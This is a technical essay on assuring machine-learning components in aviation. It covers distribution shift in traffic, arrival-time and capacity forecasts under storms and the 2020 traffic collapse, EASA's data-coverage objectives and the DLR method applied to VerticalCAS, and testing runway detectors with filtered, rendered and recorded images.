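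Corridor traffic also fits neither type of encounter model well. If the aircraft separate themselves without a controller, no common instructions correlate their movements, but their movements are still not independent because each aircraft reacts to the others. Their encounters would depend on the separation software, so an update could immediately make the encounter model out of date. At higher densities, the models would also need to include groups of three or more aircraft, because a manoeuvre that separates two aircraft can put one of them in the path of a third.

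## How storms and changing demand affect learned traffic forecasts

Flow managers decide how much traffic to let through hours ahead, whereas controllers resolve conflicts minutes ahead. If airlines have scheduled more arrivals than an airport can land, managers can start a ground delay programme, which holds flights at their departure airports so they don't have to circle near the destination. To make that decision, managers need forecasts of demand and capacity, and a single storm can make both wrong.

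### What the forecasts predict

| Forecast | Typical inputs | Common error measure |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Recent track, flight plan, wind, storms | Horizontal distance in nautical miles, vertical distance in feet |
| Arrival time | Position and speed on entering the airport's airspace, arrival route, rain | Seconds, or percentage of the actual time |
| Taxi time | Gate, runway, number of aircraft taxiing | Minutes |
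| Delay | Schedule, earlier flights by the same aircraft, weather | Share of flights in the correct class, AUC |
| Sector demand | Positions and plans of all aircraft | Number of aircraft |
| Airport capacity | Runways in use, wind, cloud ceiling, visibility | Landings or departures per period |

Mean absolute error is the average size of the errors. Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count for more. For errors of 1, 1, 1 and 9 minutes, the mean absolute error is 3 minutes and the RMSE is 4.6 minutes. For yes-or-no forecasts of delay, AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen late flight a higher risk than a randomly chosen punctual one, so guessing scores 0.5.

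Capacity is the hardest of these quantities to learn because nobody records it. An airport that lands ten aircraft in a quiet hour might have been able to land forty. Wu, Zhu and colleagues forecast capacity at 30 large American airports for the next 12 hours in *Integrated Prediction and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Air Traffic Management* (2025). For training data, they selected periods when an airport was probably full and used the number of flights it handled as its capacity. They included a period if traffic was in the top tenth for that airport, the airport handled no more than 80% of scheduled flights, or at least two flights were late and the average delay was 15 minutes or more. They acknowledge that this method may underestimate capacity in severe weather.

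### Three ways the data can shift

A storm can change the route an aircraft flies even when its flight plan stays the same. If a forecasting model has no weather data, the correct forecast for the same inputs changes, which is a shift in P(y|x), whereas a model that receives the storm's position sees a shift in its inputs, P(x). Both shift if controllers also route traffic around this storm differently from earlier ones. One detour can also affect the forecasts for other aircraft. *Probabilistic Multi-Agent Aircraft Landing Time Prediction* (2025) describes a flight at Seoul's Incheon airport that left its arrival route, probably because a controller steered it out of cloud, after which it was unclear when and in what order the other aircraft would land.

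Unusual wind changes an aircraft's ground speed but not its route. An aircraft with an airspeed of 450 knots covers 300 nautical miles in 36 minutes with a 50-knot tailwind and in 45 minutes with a 50-knot headwind. If wind is an input to the model, only the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, because the relation between wind and flying time stays the same. If wind is not an input, P(y|x) changes, unless the model can infer the wind from the aircraft's current ground speed. This distinction no longer holds near an airport, because a change in wind direction can reverse the direction in which the runways are used, and with it every arrival route.

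A change in demand alters the queues and the mix of aircraft in them. In a simple queueing model with random arrivals and service times, if a runway can handle μ departures an hour and λ aircraft join the queue each hour, each aircraft takes an average of 1/(μ − λ) hours from joining the queue to taking off. With a capacity of 40 departures an hour, that is 3 minutes when 20 aircraft join each hour, 6 minutes when 30 do and 30 minutes when 38 do. Arrivals and service times are more regular at real runways, so queues are shorter than in the model, but they still grow faster as traffic nears capacity.

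If the number of departures is an input, the increase from 30 to 38 changes only P(x), but the forecast can still fail. A straight line through the values at 20 and 30 departures gives 8.4 minutes at 38. A model built from decision trees, a common choice for such data, would give about 6 minutes because it cannot go beyond the range of its training examples. If the number of departures is not an input, P(y|x) changes. Both P(x) and P(y|x) change if the airline also sends larger aircraft, which need more spacing behind them, and the model receives the aircraft type but not the queue length.

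### Measured errors in storms

In *Enhancing aircraft arrival transit time prediction*, Lui, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) predicted the time from entering Hong Kong's terminal airspace to touchdown for 58,378 arrivals in 2018, and reported errors separately for extreme weather. About 4% of the flights (2,348) met their definition of extreme weather, and these took about four minutes longer on average.

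Their simplest forecaster receives the aircraft's position, height, heading and speed on entry, and the hour of day. The full version works in two stages. The first model estimates the probability that controllers will put the aircraft in a holding pattern, and the second uses this probability to predict the time. It also receives the arrival route, the rain along it and an estimate of the delays that the weather usually causes.

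| Forecaster and flights | RMSE | Average percentage error | Errors of 500 seconds or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, all flights | 400 s | 12.7% | 20.4% |
| Simple, extreme weather | 510 s | 14.7% | 43.5% |
| Full, all flights | 318 s | 9.7% | 9.1% |
| Full, extreme weather | 354 s | 10.2% | 16.5% |

In extreme weather, the simple forecaster's average percentage error rises by only two points, but the share of errors above eight minutes more than doubles. An arrivals manager planning a landing sequence would notice the increase in large errors much more than the change in the average. The added inputs help most in storms, where they remove more than half of the large errors.

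An average over all flights hides even more, because storms are rare. If the simple forecaster's percentage error doubled in 4% of flights, the overall figure would rise only from 12.7% to 13.2%. Storms also tend to cause many errors in the same direction at once. Thirty arrivals that are each eight minutes late can fill the holding patterns if they come within one hour, but they make little difference if they are spread over a year.

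The Hong Kong figures probably understate the errors that a model trained only on fair weather would make in a storm. Lui and colleagues appear to have trained separate models on the extreme-weather flights, so the results measure forecast errors when storm examples are available for training. They also divided flights between training and testing at random, so two aircraft delayed by the same thunderstorm can be split between the training and test sets. An LSTM, a type of neural network, had an average error of about 65% in extreme weather against 13% overall. The higher error looks more like a failure of training than an effect of the weather, because there were fewer than 2,000 storm flights to learn from.

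*Tree Memory Networks for Modelling Long-term Temporal Dependencies* (2017) tested trajectory forecasts on 1,916 flights from 27 to 29 November 2015, the days around a severe storm in South East Queensland. The new model's accuracy fell slightly, while the comparison model's error increased dramatically, even though only the comparison model received weather data in addition to past trajectories. The new model keeps a memory of earlier flights, so the detours of aircraft ahead may have given it indirect information about the storm. The test also included flights before and after the worst weather, which would make any loss of accuracy look smaller.

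Weather data don't guarantee a good forecast in a storm. The network in *Predicting Aircraft Trajectories* (2018) received data on wind and storm areas, and its first layer picked out where the storms were, but it still made large errors on flights with very unusual departures.

### Testing on other days and at other airports

Splitting flights by date gives a more realistic test than splitting them at random. Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Aeolus*, compared the two on American flights from the first half of June 2024. Averaged over seven models, the AUC for late arrivals was 0.639 with a random split and 0.582 when the test flights came after the training flights. The date split removed more than 40% of the models' apparent advantage over guessing, even though the data covered only two weeks. Accuracy can obscure this weakness because most flights are punctual, so a model can score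 well by rarely predicting a delay. One model classified 77% of flights correctly with an AUC of 0.559.

Learned forecasts can also lose accuracy in a new region. In *Queue up for takeoff*, Aghanya, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on American flights to sort arrival delays into five bands, the lowest being up to 15 minutes. Its accuracy was 0.913 on other American flights and 0.835 on European ones. A graph network trained on the same American data scored 0.596 in Europe. If 80% of European flights were in the lowest band, choosing that band every time would score 0.80, close to the first model's 0.835. That model's inputs also include the departure delay, so most of the arrival delay is already known when it makes its forecast.

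Capacity forecasts can be biased at one airport and sound at another. *Predicting the Airspace Capacity of Terminal Area under Convective Weather* used machine learning to predict capacity during thunderstorms around Guangzhou and Wuhan. The predictions were more accurate for Guangzhou, while those for Wuhan were usually too high. The suggested reasons include controllers' habits, pilots' preferences and the surrounding airspace, which weather data do not describe. Overestimates are more harmful than underestimates because managers who rely on them will release more aircraft than the airspace can handle.

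A storm-avoidance model from MIT Lincoln Laboratory had a stricter test. *Evaluation of the Convective Weather Avoidance Model for Arrival Traffic* describes training the model on five storm days and testing it on six others, in a variety of terminal areas. No storm could contribute to both sets. Six days are still very few for setting a limit, because flights on the same day share the same weather and so provide much less evidence than the same number of independent flights would.

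### The traffic collapse of 2020

In April 2020, European traffic was almost 90% below its level a year earlier. The pandemic was a natural experiment in how a change in demand affects models trained on 2019 data. The drop in traffic changed the distribution of inputs, P(x), for any model that used traffic counts. Queues also disappeared, so flights arrived early because airlines had built time for congestion into their schedules. For a model that received the schedule but not the traffic, this changed the relationship between inputs and outcomes, P(y|x).

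The clean test is to train a model on data from before the pandemic collapse in air travel, freeze it, and follow its errors through the collapse and recovery. *Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19* (2021) used this design for airline pricing. It trained a model of ticket purchases on data from March to December 2019, tracked it from January 2020 to April 2021, and found that the distribution of one input had changed since the start of the pandemic. The result can't be carried over to traffic forecasts because it concerns passengers' purchases, not aircraft movements.

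Xu and colleagues studied flight delays in 2020 but did not include a model trained before the pandemic. They trained three models on flights from March to August 2020, trained them again on July and August alone, and tested both versions on September and October. Leaving out the four earlier months raised the AUC by 0.010 to 0.023, even though it left less training data. Including the most disrupted months apparently made predictions for the recovery worse. Part of the gain may come from using more recent data, which could help in any year, but they did not repeat the comparison for a normal year.

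*Distributionally Robust Ground Delay Programs with Learning-Driven Airport Capacity Predictions* (2024) trained on weather and flights from 1 January to 30 December 2019 and forecast capacity only for the next day. One day cannot show how a forecast behaves in unusual conditions, and the data ends a few months before traffic collapsed in spring 2020. Extending the data into that period would have required care with the training labels. Wu and colleagues count an airport as full when it handles less than 80% of its scheduled flights, so an almost empty airport could have been labelled full because airlines had cancelled many flights at short notice.

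Not every change in weather or demand calls for retraining on recent data. *Analyzing Flight Delay Prediction Under Concept Drift* (2021) uses "concept drift" only for changes in how delay arises. If only the inputs change, the relation between inputs and delay still holds, and the developer mainly needs examples from the new range of inputs.

### When the weather forecast is wrong

Veillette, Matthews and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting Weather Impact on Airspace Flow Using Multiple Forecasts*, note that programmes to limit traffic through an area need several hours of planning to be effective, so flow managers must act before a storm arrives. A traffic model that works well with observed weather will then have to use predicted weather, which is itself a distribution shift. If a storm moves at 30 knots and the forecast has its speed wrong by 20%, the predicted position will be off by 12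 nautical miles after two hours, which can be enough for the storm to block a different arrival route from the one forecast.

Let w be the actual weather, f the weather forecast and y the traffic. If f affects traffic only through the weather that follows, then:

P(y|f) = Σ P(y|w) × P(w|f), summed over the possible weather w

The first factor is the traffic model and the second is the reliability of the weather forecast. Suppose a route normally takes 40 aircraft an hour. After a certain forecast, there is an even chance that the storm misses the route, leaving room for 36, or hits it, leaving room for 12. The average is 24, which occurs in neither case, so a manager needs to know both possible rates and their probabilities. In practice the forecast also affects traffic directly, because managers hold flights for storms that never come.

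Veillette, Iskenderian and Matthews (2014), in *Forecast Confidence Measures for Deterministic Storm-scale Aviation Forecasts*, point out that the uncertainty of storm forecasts up to eight hours ahead varies with the general weather situation. A limit on lead time alone is therefore not adequate. Small errors in the weather forecast can also cause large errors in the traffic forecast. According to *A Predictive Services Architecture for Efficient Airspace Operations* (2025), weather determines the runway configuration, which determines airport capacity. An error of a few degrees in the wind direction may make no difference, or it may lead to a forecast with the wrong runways and change the predicted capacity by a third.

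Planners can allow for some forecast error. Wu and colleagues' model predicts a probability for each possible capacity, and their planning method prepares for the worst distribution within a set distance of the predicted one. When they artificially reduced capacities to imitate wrong forecasts, the method did up to 15.6% better than planning that relied on the predicted probabilities alone. Setting a larger distance guards against larger errors, but the plan will then hold flights unnecessarily when the forecast is right.

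### What a limit on a forecast looks like

Existing storm tools express weather in terms that could define an operating limit. The Route Availability Planning Tool, which Worris, Veillette and colleagues (2020) describe, turns a 30-minute storm forecast into a rating of green, yellow or red for each departure route. A newer tool, Traffic Flow Impact, uses machine learning to combine several weather forecasts into a measure called permeability, which the trade magazine R&D World describes as the amount of an airspace that remains usable during storms. Matthews, Veillette and colleagues (2017) found in *Translating Convective Weather Forecasts into Strategic Traffic Management Decision Aids* that permeability agreed with measured traffic flows. But Jones and Glina (2019) caution in *Estimating Flow Rates in Convective Weather* that the few tools of this kind have considerable uncertainty.

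These scales describe the airspace, but the reliability of a traffic forecast may follow a different pattern. Traffic on a fully blocked route is easy to forecast because nobody will fly there. A partly blocked route is probably the hardest case, because one crew may fly through a gap that the next crew refuses. Developers should therefore measure forecast errors in each band of permeability before choosing a threshold.

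An entry in the operational design domain for an arrival-time forecast could read, with illustrative values, "The forecast is valid up to 60 minutes ahead, when there are 15 to 45 arrivals an hour and predicted storms cover no more than 20% of the arrival routes within 100 nautical miles. Within these limits, at least 90% of errors are below five minutes." The minimum number of arrivals would have excluded April 2020. The entry specifies predicted storms because the tool will use storm forecasts in operation, so the developer must also test it with archived forecasts rather than the weather that actually occurred.

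Beyond the threshold, the tool can withdraw its forecast or widen the range of times it gives. Widening the range keeps a forecast available when storms are near, which is when managers need it most, but the wider range needs to be tested separately. The test can use two measures from the 2024 capacity study, the coverage rate (how often the actual value falls inside the predicted range) and the average length of the range. Coverage of arrival times may be 90% across all days but only 60% on storm days, and an hour-long range may always contain the true arrival time yet be too wide to help plan a landing sequence.

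## Checking that the test data cover the whole domain

An operational design domain (ODD) sets ranges for conditions such as visibility, traffic or storm cover, but developers can test only individual points within those ranges. Under Objective DM-08 in EASA's guidance, the applicant checks that the data were adequate by verifying that the team identified the component's inputs correctly, reassessing the ODD, and confirming that the data sets meet their requirements. The applicant must also show that the test data cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". EASA suggests ways to measure these two properties but does not set the required level.

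A test set is complete if it covers every relevant region of the ODD. It is representative if each condition is as common in the data as in operation, according to the distribution stated in the ODD.

### Rare fog

Suppose the ODD of a runway detector includes fog, and 1% of approaches are foggy. A representative test set of 10,000 images then contains about 100 foggy ones. If the developer divides these into ten bands of distance and ten of sun height, there are 100 combinations, with an average of one image each. Even if all the combinations are equally likely, a random sample will leave about 37 of them empty, so the test set is representative but incomplete.

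To fill the gaps, the developer could collect ten images for every foggy combination. The set would then have 1,000 foggy images out of 10,900, about nine times the share of foggy approaches in service. If the detector fails on 40% of foggy images and 1% of the others, it will fail on 4.6% of the test images but only 1.4% of approaches in service. The developer can correct for this by measuring the two failure rates separately and weighting them by how common each condition is, provided the ODD includes those frequencies.

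A single random sample can both match operation and cover the ODD only if it is very large. If the rarest permitted combination of conditions occurs once in a million approaches, the sample needs about a million images to contain it once on average. Keeping two test sets, one that copies operation and one spread across the ODD, usually requires less data. This division fits well with EASA's preference for real test data, with synthetic data added for cases such as the limit of the flight envelope.

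### Measuring representativeness

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, compare the data for each ODD parameter with a target distribution. The team, from DLR, takes the target from real-world records if there are any. Otherwise it uses reference simulations, then a physical assumption such as a uniform distribution, and finally expert knowledge or standards. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

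D = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

P(x) is the target share of bin x, and Q(x) is its share in the test data. D is zero when the two distributions match. The DLR team proposes calling a value below 0.05 excellent, below 0.15 good, below 0.30 moderate, below 0.50 poor, and 0.50 or above a fail. These grades are rules of thumb and have no regulatory force. An empty bin would make D infinite, so the team gives it a share of one in a million.

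Leaving out a rare condition hardly affects this measure, because the formula weights each bin by its target share. In the fog example with two bins (fog and no fog), the test set with nine times too much fog has a D of about 0.06, and a test set with no fog has a D of about 0.08. Both would count as good, although the second contains no evidence about fog.

EASA also mentions the chi-squared test, which checks whether the difference between the data and the target is larger than chance would explain. The result depends heavily on the amount of data. Suppose a condition should make up 10% of the data but makes up 10.3%. The test statistic is 0.1 with 1,000 samples and 197 with 1.97 million. The usual threshold for rejecting a match between two bins is 3.84, so the larger data set fails even though the difference hardly matters. Stefani and colleagues therefore found the test unsuitable for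 large data sets. They use the divergence together with Cramér's V, which removes the effect of sample size.

Comparing one parameter at a time can also miss gaps. A test set can have the right amount of fog and the right amount of low sun but no image with both. The DLR process therefore adds a completeness analysis once the data are representative. The team argues that adding data to correct the frequencies changes the mix of combinations, which would invalidate an earlier completeness check. But added data cannot remove a combination that the set already covers, whereas adding examples of rare combinations does change the frequencies. If one test set has to serve both purposes, checking completeness first seems more sensible.

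### A million combinations

Six parameters that affect camera images are visibility, rainfall rate, water depth on the runway, cloud base, and the sun's height and bearing. If a developer divides each into ten bins, there are one million combinations. The roughly 110,000 images in the LARD 2.0 runway dataset would cover only about 11% of them even if each image showed a different combination. If all combinations are equally likely, a million randomly sampled images would cover about 63% of them, and covering every one would take about 14 million. A seventh parameter with ten bins would make the number of combinations ten times larger.

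Another of EASA's objectives, LM-16, is much easier to meet because the performance evaluation only has to cover all pairs of ODD parameters. Six parameters form 15 pairs with 100 combinations of bins each, or 1,500 in total. Each image covers 15 of these combinations, one for each pair, so about 120 well-chosen images are enough. However, such a set may not include low sun over a wet runway in haze, because that situation depends on at least three parameters.

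### Reducing the number of combinations

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that is meant to cover every relevant combination rather than every pair. It first reduces the space, then checks which parts of the reduced space the data cover.

The first step is grouping, which merges parameters that describe similar conditions. For example, the type and intensity of precipitation can become a single parameter. Developers must check that merging parameters does not hide differences that affect safety. In the weather example, merging rainfall rate with water depth would cut the million combinations to 100,000, but it could hide cases where the runway is still wet after a shower.

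The next step is a dependency analysis, which distinguishes relationships set by physical laws from those that developers can only estimate from data. Developers can calculate the sun's height exactly from the date, time and place, but they have to estimate the relation between rain and visibility from records because it varies from one shower to the next.

The third step turns these relationships into constraints. At 50 degrees north, the sun never rises more than about 63.5 degrees above the horizon. If all the airports are at that latitude or further north and the sun-height bins are 9 degrees wide, the top two bins are always empty, so the developer can remove 200,000 of the million combinations without losing any possible conditions. Developers need the certification authority's agreement to remove combinations that are merely unlikely. The method also allows them to exclude combinations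 that are possible but not critical to safety, which takes more judgement.

Developers divide the parameters into bins last, so that they do not spend effort dividing regions they have already excluded. Bins should be narrower where a small change in the parameter affects safety more. For visibility, a developer might use 500-metre bins near the limit and 5-kilometre bins in clear air. The method needs parameters with a natural order, so developers first have to convert a category such as time of day into a level of illumination. Runway materials such as asphalt and concrete have no natural order, so they would need separate treatment.

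The result is a coverage ratio:

coverage = combinations reached by at least one data point / combinations left after reduction

The method requires a ratio of 1. If the ratio is lower, the method lists the missing combinations, and developers turn these into new test scenarios and calculate the ratio again.

### The VerticalCAS case

The DLR team tried the method on VerticalCAS, a simplified vertical version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system. The table shows the five variables that make up its ODD.

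| Variable | Range | Bins at first | Bins used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the intruder relative to own aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | 9 possible values | 9 | 1 |

The original bins give 55,296,000 combinations. Stefani and colleagues reduced the intruder's vertical speed and the previous advisory to one bin each, which cut the total by 99.7%, to 192,000. They did not group any parameters, and they divided each variable into bins of equal width instead of using narrower bins where safety was most sensitive.

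Two constraints then reduced the space further. The first removes encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart vertically to come within 100 feet of each other in the time left. The simulated intruder flies level, so the gap can close by at most 3,200 feet a minute, or 53.3 feet a second. The largest relevant height difference with τ seconds left is therefore:

h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet

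With 10 seconds left, the limit is 633 feet. With about 26 seconds or more left, the whole range of heights remains relevant. The second constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically, such as when the own aircraft is below the intruder and descending. Together, the constraints cut the 192,000 combinations by 60.2%, to 76,416.

The team then compared this space with 1.97 million rows of data from its earlier simulations. The data reached 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, or 3.36%. After the constraints, they reached 2,001 of 76,416, or 2.62%. The constraints had therefore removed as irrelevant more than two-thirds of the combinations that the simulations reached. Low coverage was to be expected, because the team had not designed those simulations to cover the ODD. But the result shows that the number of rows is a poor measure of coverage, since many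 rows can fall in the same combination. Here, each combination reached had about 305 rows on average.

The team says the reduction discards no combination relevant to safety. That is convincing for the height limit, because no permitted climb or descent could close the gap in time. It is less convincing for aircraft that are moving apart, because the system could make a safe encounter dangerous by wrongly telling a descending aircraft below the intruder to climb. A test should look for that error. The variable ranges imply that the height limit removes about a fifth of the combinations and the second constraint removes half of the rest, so without the second constraint the reduction would be about 20% instead of 60%.

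Because two variables are fixed, even full coverage of the 76,416 combinations would provide no evidence about climbing or descending intruders. It also would not show how the system responds to the same encounter after different previous advisories, even though the system uses the previous advisory to avoid switching back and forth.

### Other ways to measure coverage

A convex hull around the test data gives a clear outer boundary but does not show how densely the data fill it. With the three VerticalCAS variables that still have several bins, eight test points at the corners of the space would give a hull that covers all of it, and thousands more tests inside would not change that hull. Hulls also become hard to calculate when there are many parameters.

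The hypersphere method treats all the space within a chosen radius of each data point as covered, so the result depends heavily on that radius. Suppose an ODD allows visibility from 3 to 30 kilometres, and the test data contain values of 5, 15 and 25. With a radius of 1 kilometre, the three points cover 6 of the 27 kilometres, or 22%. With a radius of 5 kilometres, the three intervals total 30 kilometres, or 111% of the range, because the first interval extends below the 3-kilometre minimum.

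Kernel density estimation places a smooth bump on every data point and adds the bumps together. In a 2024 comparison, Hirschle and colleagues favoured this approach because it copes better with many parameters and shows where data are thin. But wide bumps can hide a narrow gap, and the developer still has to decide how much density is enough. Christensen and colleagues use a closely related method to derive an ODD from recorded operations. A developer who uses their method should not then measure coverage with the same records, because an ODD derived from a set of data will appear well covered by that set.

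Vine copulas describe how parameters vary together by linking them in pairs. They can show that heavy rain rarely occurs with long visibility, which helps developers concentrate on realistic combinations. For six parameters, a full model needs 15 linked pairs, each with its own settings to estimate. The model doesn't reduce the number of combinations, so it helps meet a strict completeness requirement only if the authority lets the developer exclude unlikely ones. Its estimates are least reliable for rare combinations, which are the ones the developer would want to exclude.

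The closest predecessor to the DLR method is a check in ForMuLA, a 2023 report by EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace. The report's example is a neural network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance on the ground. It proposes dividing the ODD into subspaces and checking that each contains enough examples. According to Stefani and colleagues, however, the report demonstrated this only for combinations of mission pattern and operating environment, with a visual check of the result. It also did not specify how small the subspaces should be, and almost any data set will pass if they are large enough.

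ForMuLA also tested representativeness, using a chi-squared test to compare the duration of each phase of flight with a bell curve specified in the ODD. The test gave only a pass or a fail. It could reject data that visibly matched the curve, and changing the significance level could reverse the result.

### What MLEAP found

EASA commissioned a two-year project, MLEAP, to find practical ways of meeting the agency's objectives for machine learning. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) identifies more than 15 factors that influence the completeness and representativeness of data, and draws on more than 80 earlier publications and tools. The researchers tried the most promising methods on small practice data sets, then on larger ones, and finally on aviation data. The aviation data included photographs of aircraft damage and tables for ACAS Xu, the version of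 ACAS X for drones.

None of the methods isolated any of the factors, mostly because they were designed for other purposes. The results were "fuzzy" and needed careful expert analysis. The consortium rejected few methods outright and found the results encouraging overall, but no method was good enough to use alone. The methods it tried on speech recordings produced no useful results.

MLEAP recommends using both the ODD and the trained model to judge the data. Developers use the ODD to decide what to collect before training, and the model's errors afterwards to find where they need more. However, EASA warns that changing the data or the training after a disappointing test may invalidate the test set. If it does, the developer needs a new, independent one.

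Coverage is hard to check partly because the ODD itself can be vague. In a presentation of the project, EASA (2024) described the permitted photographs of aircraft damage as having "acceptable" lighting and blur. Testers cannot calculate how much of the acceptable range a data set covers until that range has numerical limits.

### What one test in a bin can prove

A combination counts as covered once one data point falls inside it, even if the component fails that test. If the component fails in 30% of the situations within a combination, a single test there will still pass 70% of the time. Stefani and colleagues compare this with an older finding that, in ordinary software, running a faulty line of code reveals the fault only if it corrupts the program's state and the corruption reaches the output.

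They reply that coverage is necessary for safety but not sufficient, and that it complements tests of behaviour. This answers the objection about single tests well. A developer who has no data from a region cannot claim to have tested performance there, and the list of missing combinations shows where to test next. The developer can then require more than one test in each bin and report both the coverage and the component's score in each bin. How many tests each bin needs depends on the failure rate the developer wants to demonstrate.

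Full coverage of VerticalCAS would require data for another 74,415 combinations, and the coverage ratio treats them all as equally important. Critics of uniform coverage prefer to test situations in proportion to how often they occur, because faults in common situations cause more failures. That would reduce the expected number of failures faster, but it would delay testing of the rare and possibly severe cases that a completeness check is meant to find. As a compromise, the DLR team lets developers exclude very improbable combinations if the authority agrees.

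Parameters missing from the ODD are the more serious weakness, because they can make a coverage ratio of 1 misleading. Bougacha and colleagues compared five image sources that would all score nearly the same on a coverage measure based on distance, angle and weather. Yet a detector trained on one source did poorly on the others because they differed in texture and rendering, which the ODD did not list.

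DM-08 addresses this problem by requiring applicants to reassess the ODD and the inputs, but that depends on someone noticing what is missing. EASA accepts that no list of parameters can describe every image background, and suggests adding methods that examine the images themselves. One method reduces each image to two or three numbers and plots them, so that empty areas in the plot may reveal missing data. Another uses a function to estimate how likely a data set is to come from the intended conditions. If that function is a neural network, it needs its own assurance. Christensen and colleagues left such detectors out of their method because each would require another ODD.

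Even a complete list of parameters describes only the inputs. A neural network's internal activity can differ greatly between two inputs in the same bin and be almost the same for two distant inputs. To find out whether the tests in a bin would reveal an error, Stefani and colleagues suggest deliberately inserting faults and checking whether the tests detect them.

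## Testing with simulated weather and in real flight

A coverage check lists the conditions for which developers have no test data. For a camera-based function, they can fill these gaps by adding weather to existing photographs with a filter, rendering the scene in a simulator, or recording real images in flight.

| Source of images | What the tester controls | What is physically wrong | Main cost |
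|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered photographs | Type and strength of the weather | Shadows, reflections and camera noise remain those of the original day | Very little, because the original labels still apply |
| Rendered scenes | Aircraft position, camera, time and weather | Textures and lighting, and often the link between a fog setting and real visibility | Building and calibrating the scenes |
| Recorded flights | Route and departure time, but not the weather | Nothing in the image, though the labels can be wrong | Aircraft, crew and labelling |

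### Adding weather to photographs

Fog is the easiest weather to add to images, because a filter can apply the earlier dehazing formula in reverse. The filter needs the distance to the object shown at each pixel. *FlyAwareV2* (2025), a dataset of drone images of cities, used this method because flying drones in heavy rain or dense fog proved impractical.

A fog filter that uses the wrong distances adds the wrong amount of fog. If a camera is 3 kilometres from the near end of a 3-kilometre runway and visibility is also 3 kilometres, the near end keeps 5% of its contrast and the far end 0.25%. A filter that applies the near end's fog to the whole picture leaves the far end with 20 times too much contrast. Approach images suit fog filters in this respect, because the ground around a runway is nearly flat and developers can calculate the distances from the aircraft's position.

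Images with fog added by a filter also have too little camera noise. Real fog weakens the light before it reaches the camera, and the sensor then adds its usual noise. A filter works on the finished picture, so it reduces the noise along with the contrast. In the earlier example, fog reduced the difference between runway and grass from 40 brightness steps to 9. If the camera's noise is 2 steps, a real foggy image still has 2 steps of noise, while the filtered photograph has less than half a step, which makes the runway much easier to find. Developers can add the missing noise afterwards, but sharp shadows from the original sunny day are harder to remove.

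No such formula exists for rain or night, because their appearance depends on lamps, reflections and surface materials. The simple filters in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) imitate snow by overexposing bright areas and pasting in flakes, and night by reducing brightness. A darkened photograph of a daytime runway still shows painted markings and lacks the runway lights.

A filter can even produce the wrong kind of weather. *A-BDD* (2024), which presents a set of filtered driving images, reports that a weather classifier labelled 46% of the images with the lightest artificial rain as fog and only about 10% as rain, although a measure of image similarity placed these images closer to real rain. The filter deliberately combined features of rain and fog, so there was no single right label, but a "rain test" on such images could largely measure the effect of fog.

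### Rendering the whole scene

In a rendered scene, a tester can change the weather while keeping everything else the same. *PASS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a landing simulator that keeps the flight path, camera and runway fixed while the light or weather changes, or while birds cross in front of the runway. If a detector then does worse, the tester knows that the change caused it, whereas a real foggy approach also differs from a clear one in wind, path and time of day.

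Simulators are also useful when a project has few recordings. Airbus's research unit Acubed began its work on camera-based landing with recordings of a few landings at Toulouse, most of them unlabelled. Acubed's *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* describes how engineers used images from the flight simulator X-Plane, adjusted to match the real camera's resolution, lens and exposure. A network trained only on those images did "surprisingly well" on real ones, but Acubed gave no figures.

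Chigot and colleagues trained one detector only on X-Plane daytime images and another on real images. On real daytime images, the first scored 0.590 and the second 0.586. The simulated training set was much larger, with 10,000 images from 199 airports against 1,000 from 19, and both detectors had already been trained on ordinary photographs. A detector can therefore learn from simulated images to handle real ones. But Chigot and colleagues tested only on real images, so their results don't show whether a score on simulated images predicts the score on real ones, which a tester needs to know.

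The simulator's fog setting also needs to be converted to a physical unit, because a result at "40% fog" cannot support a visibility limit in kilometres. Developers can do this by placing dark objects at known distances in the rendered scene, measuring how quickly their contrast falls with distance, and calculating the meteorological optical range.

### The LARD 2.0 images and benchmark

Bougacha and colleagues rendered the approaches in LARD 2.0 with five image sources. Three are virtual globes (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS), which lay satellite or aerial photographs over a model of the terrain, and two are flight simulators (X-Plane and Flight Simulator). The same scenario description sets the aircraft's position and attitude, the date and the time for all five. Because an error of a few metres at a runway corner makes a label unusable, the team measured the corners separately in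 each source.

The dataset covers 260 airports with about 980 runways. Thirty images per runway from each source would total about 147,000, but the team discarded roughly a quarter of them because the aircraft was inside a hillside or the runway markings were missing or badly degraded. The remaining images may therefore underrepresent mountain airports. Rendering took 15 to 40 hours per source, or about 2 to 5 seconds an image.

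For the benchmark, Bougacha and colleagues trained 11 versions of the detector YOLOv11: five on one source each, five on four sources each, and one on all five sources. They tested the versions on airports that were not in any version's training data. The version trained on all five sources had the best average score. Among the versions trained on a single source, the one trained on Google Earth had the best results and the one trained on X-Plane had the worst.

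Training on positions just outside the approach cone lowered the score inside it from 0.697 to 0.627, mainly because the test counted correct boxes around the extra runways as false alarms. Under a scoring rule that accepts such boxes, the score was 0.688 without the extra training and 0.698 with it. Near a limit, a score can therefore depend as much on how testers count detections just beyond that limit as on the detector.

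All the benchmark's scores come from rendered images. The closest evidence on real footage comes from the first LARD dataset, which included about 1,800 labelled frames from landing videos. The YOLO-RWY detector, trained on that dataset's rendered images, scored about a fifth lower on ordinary real frames than on rendered ones.

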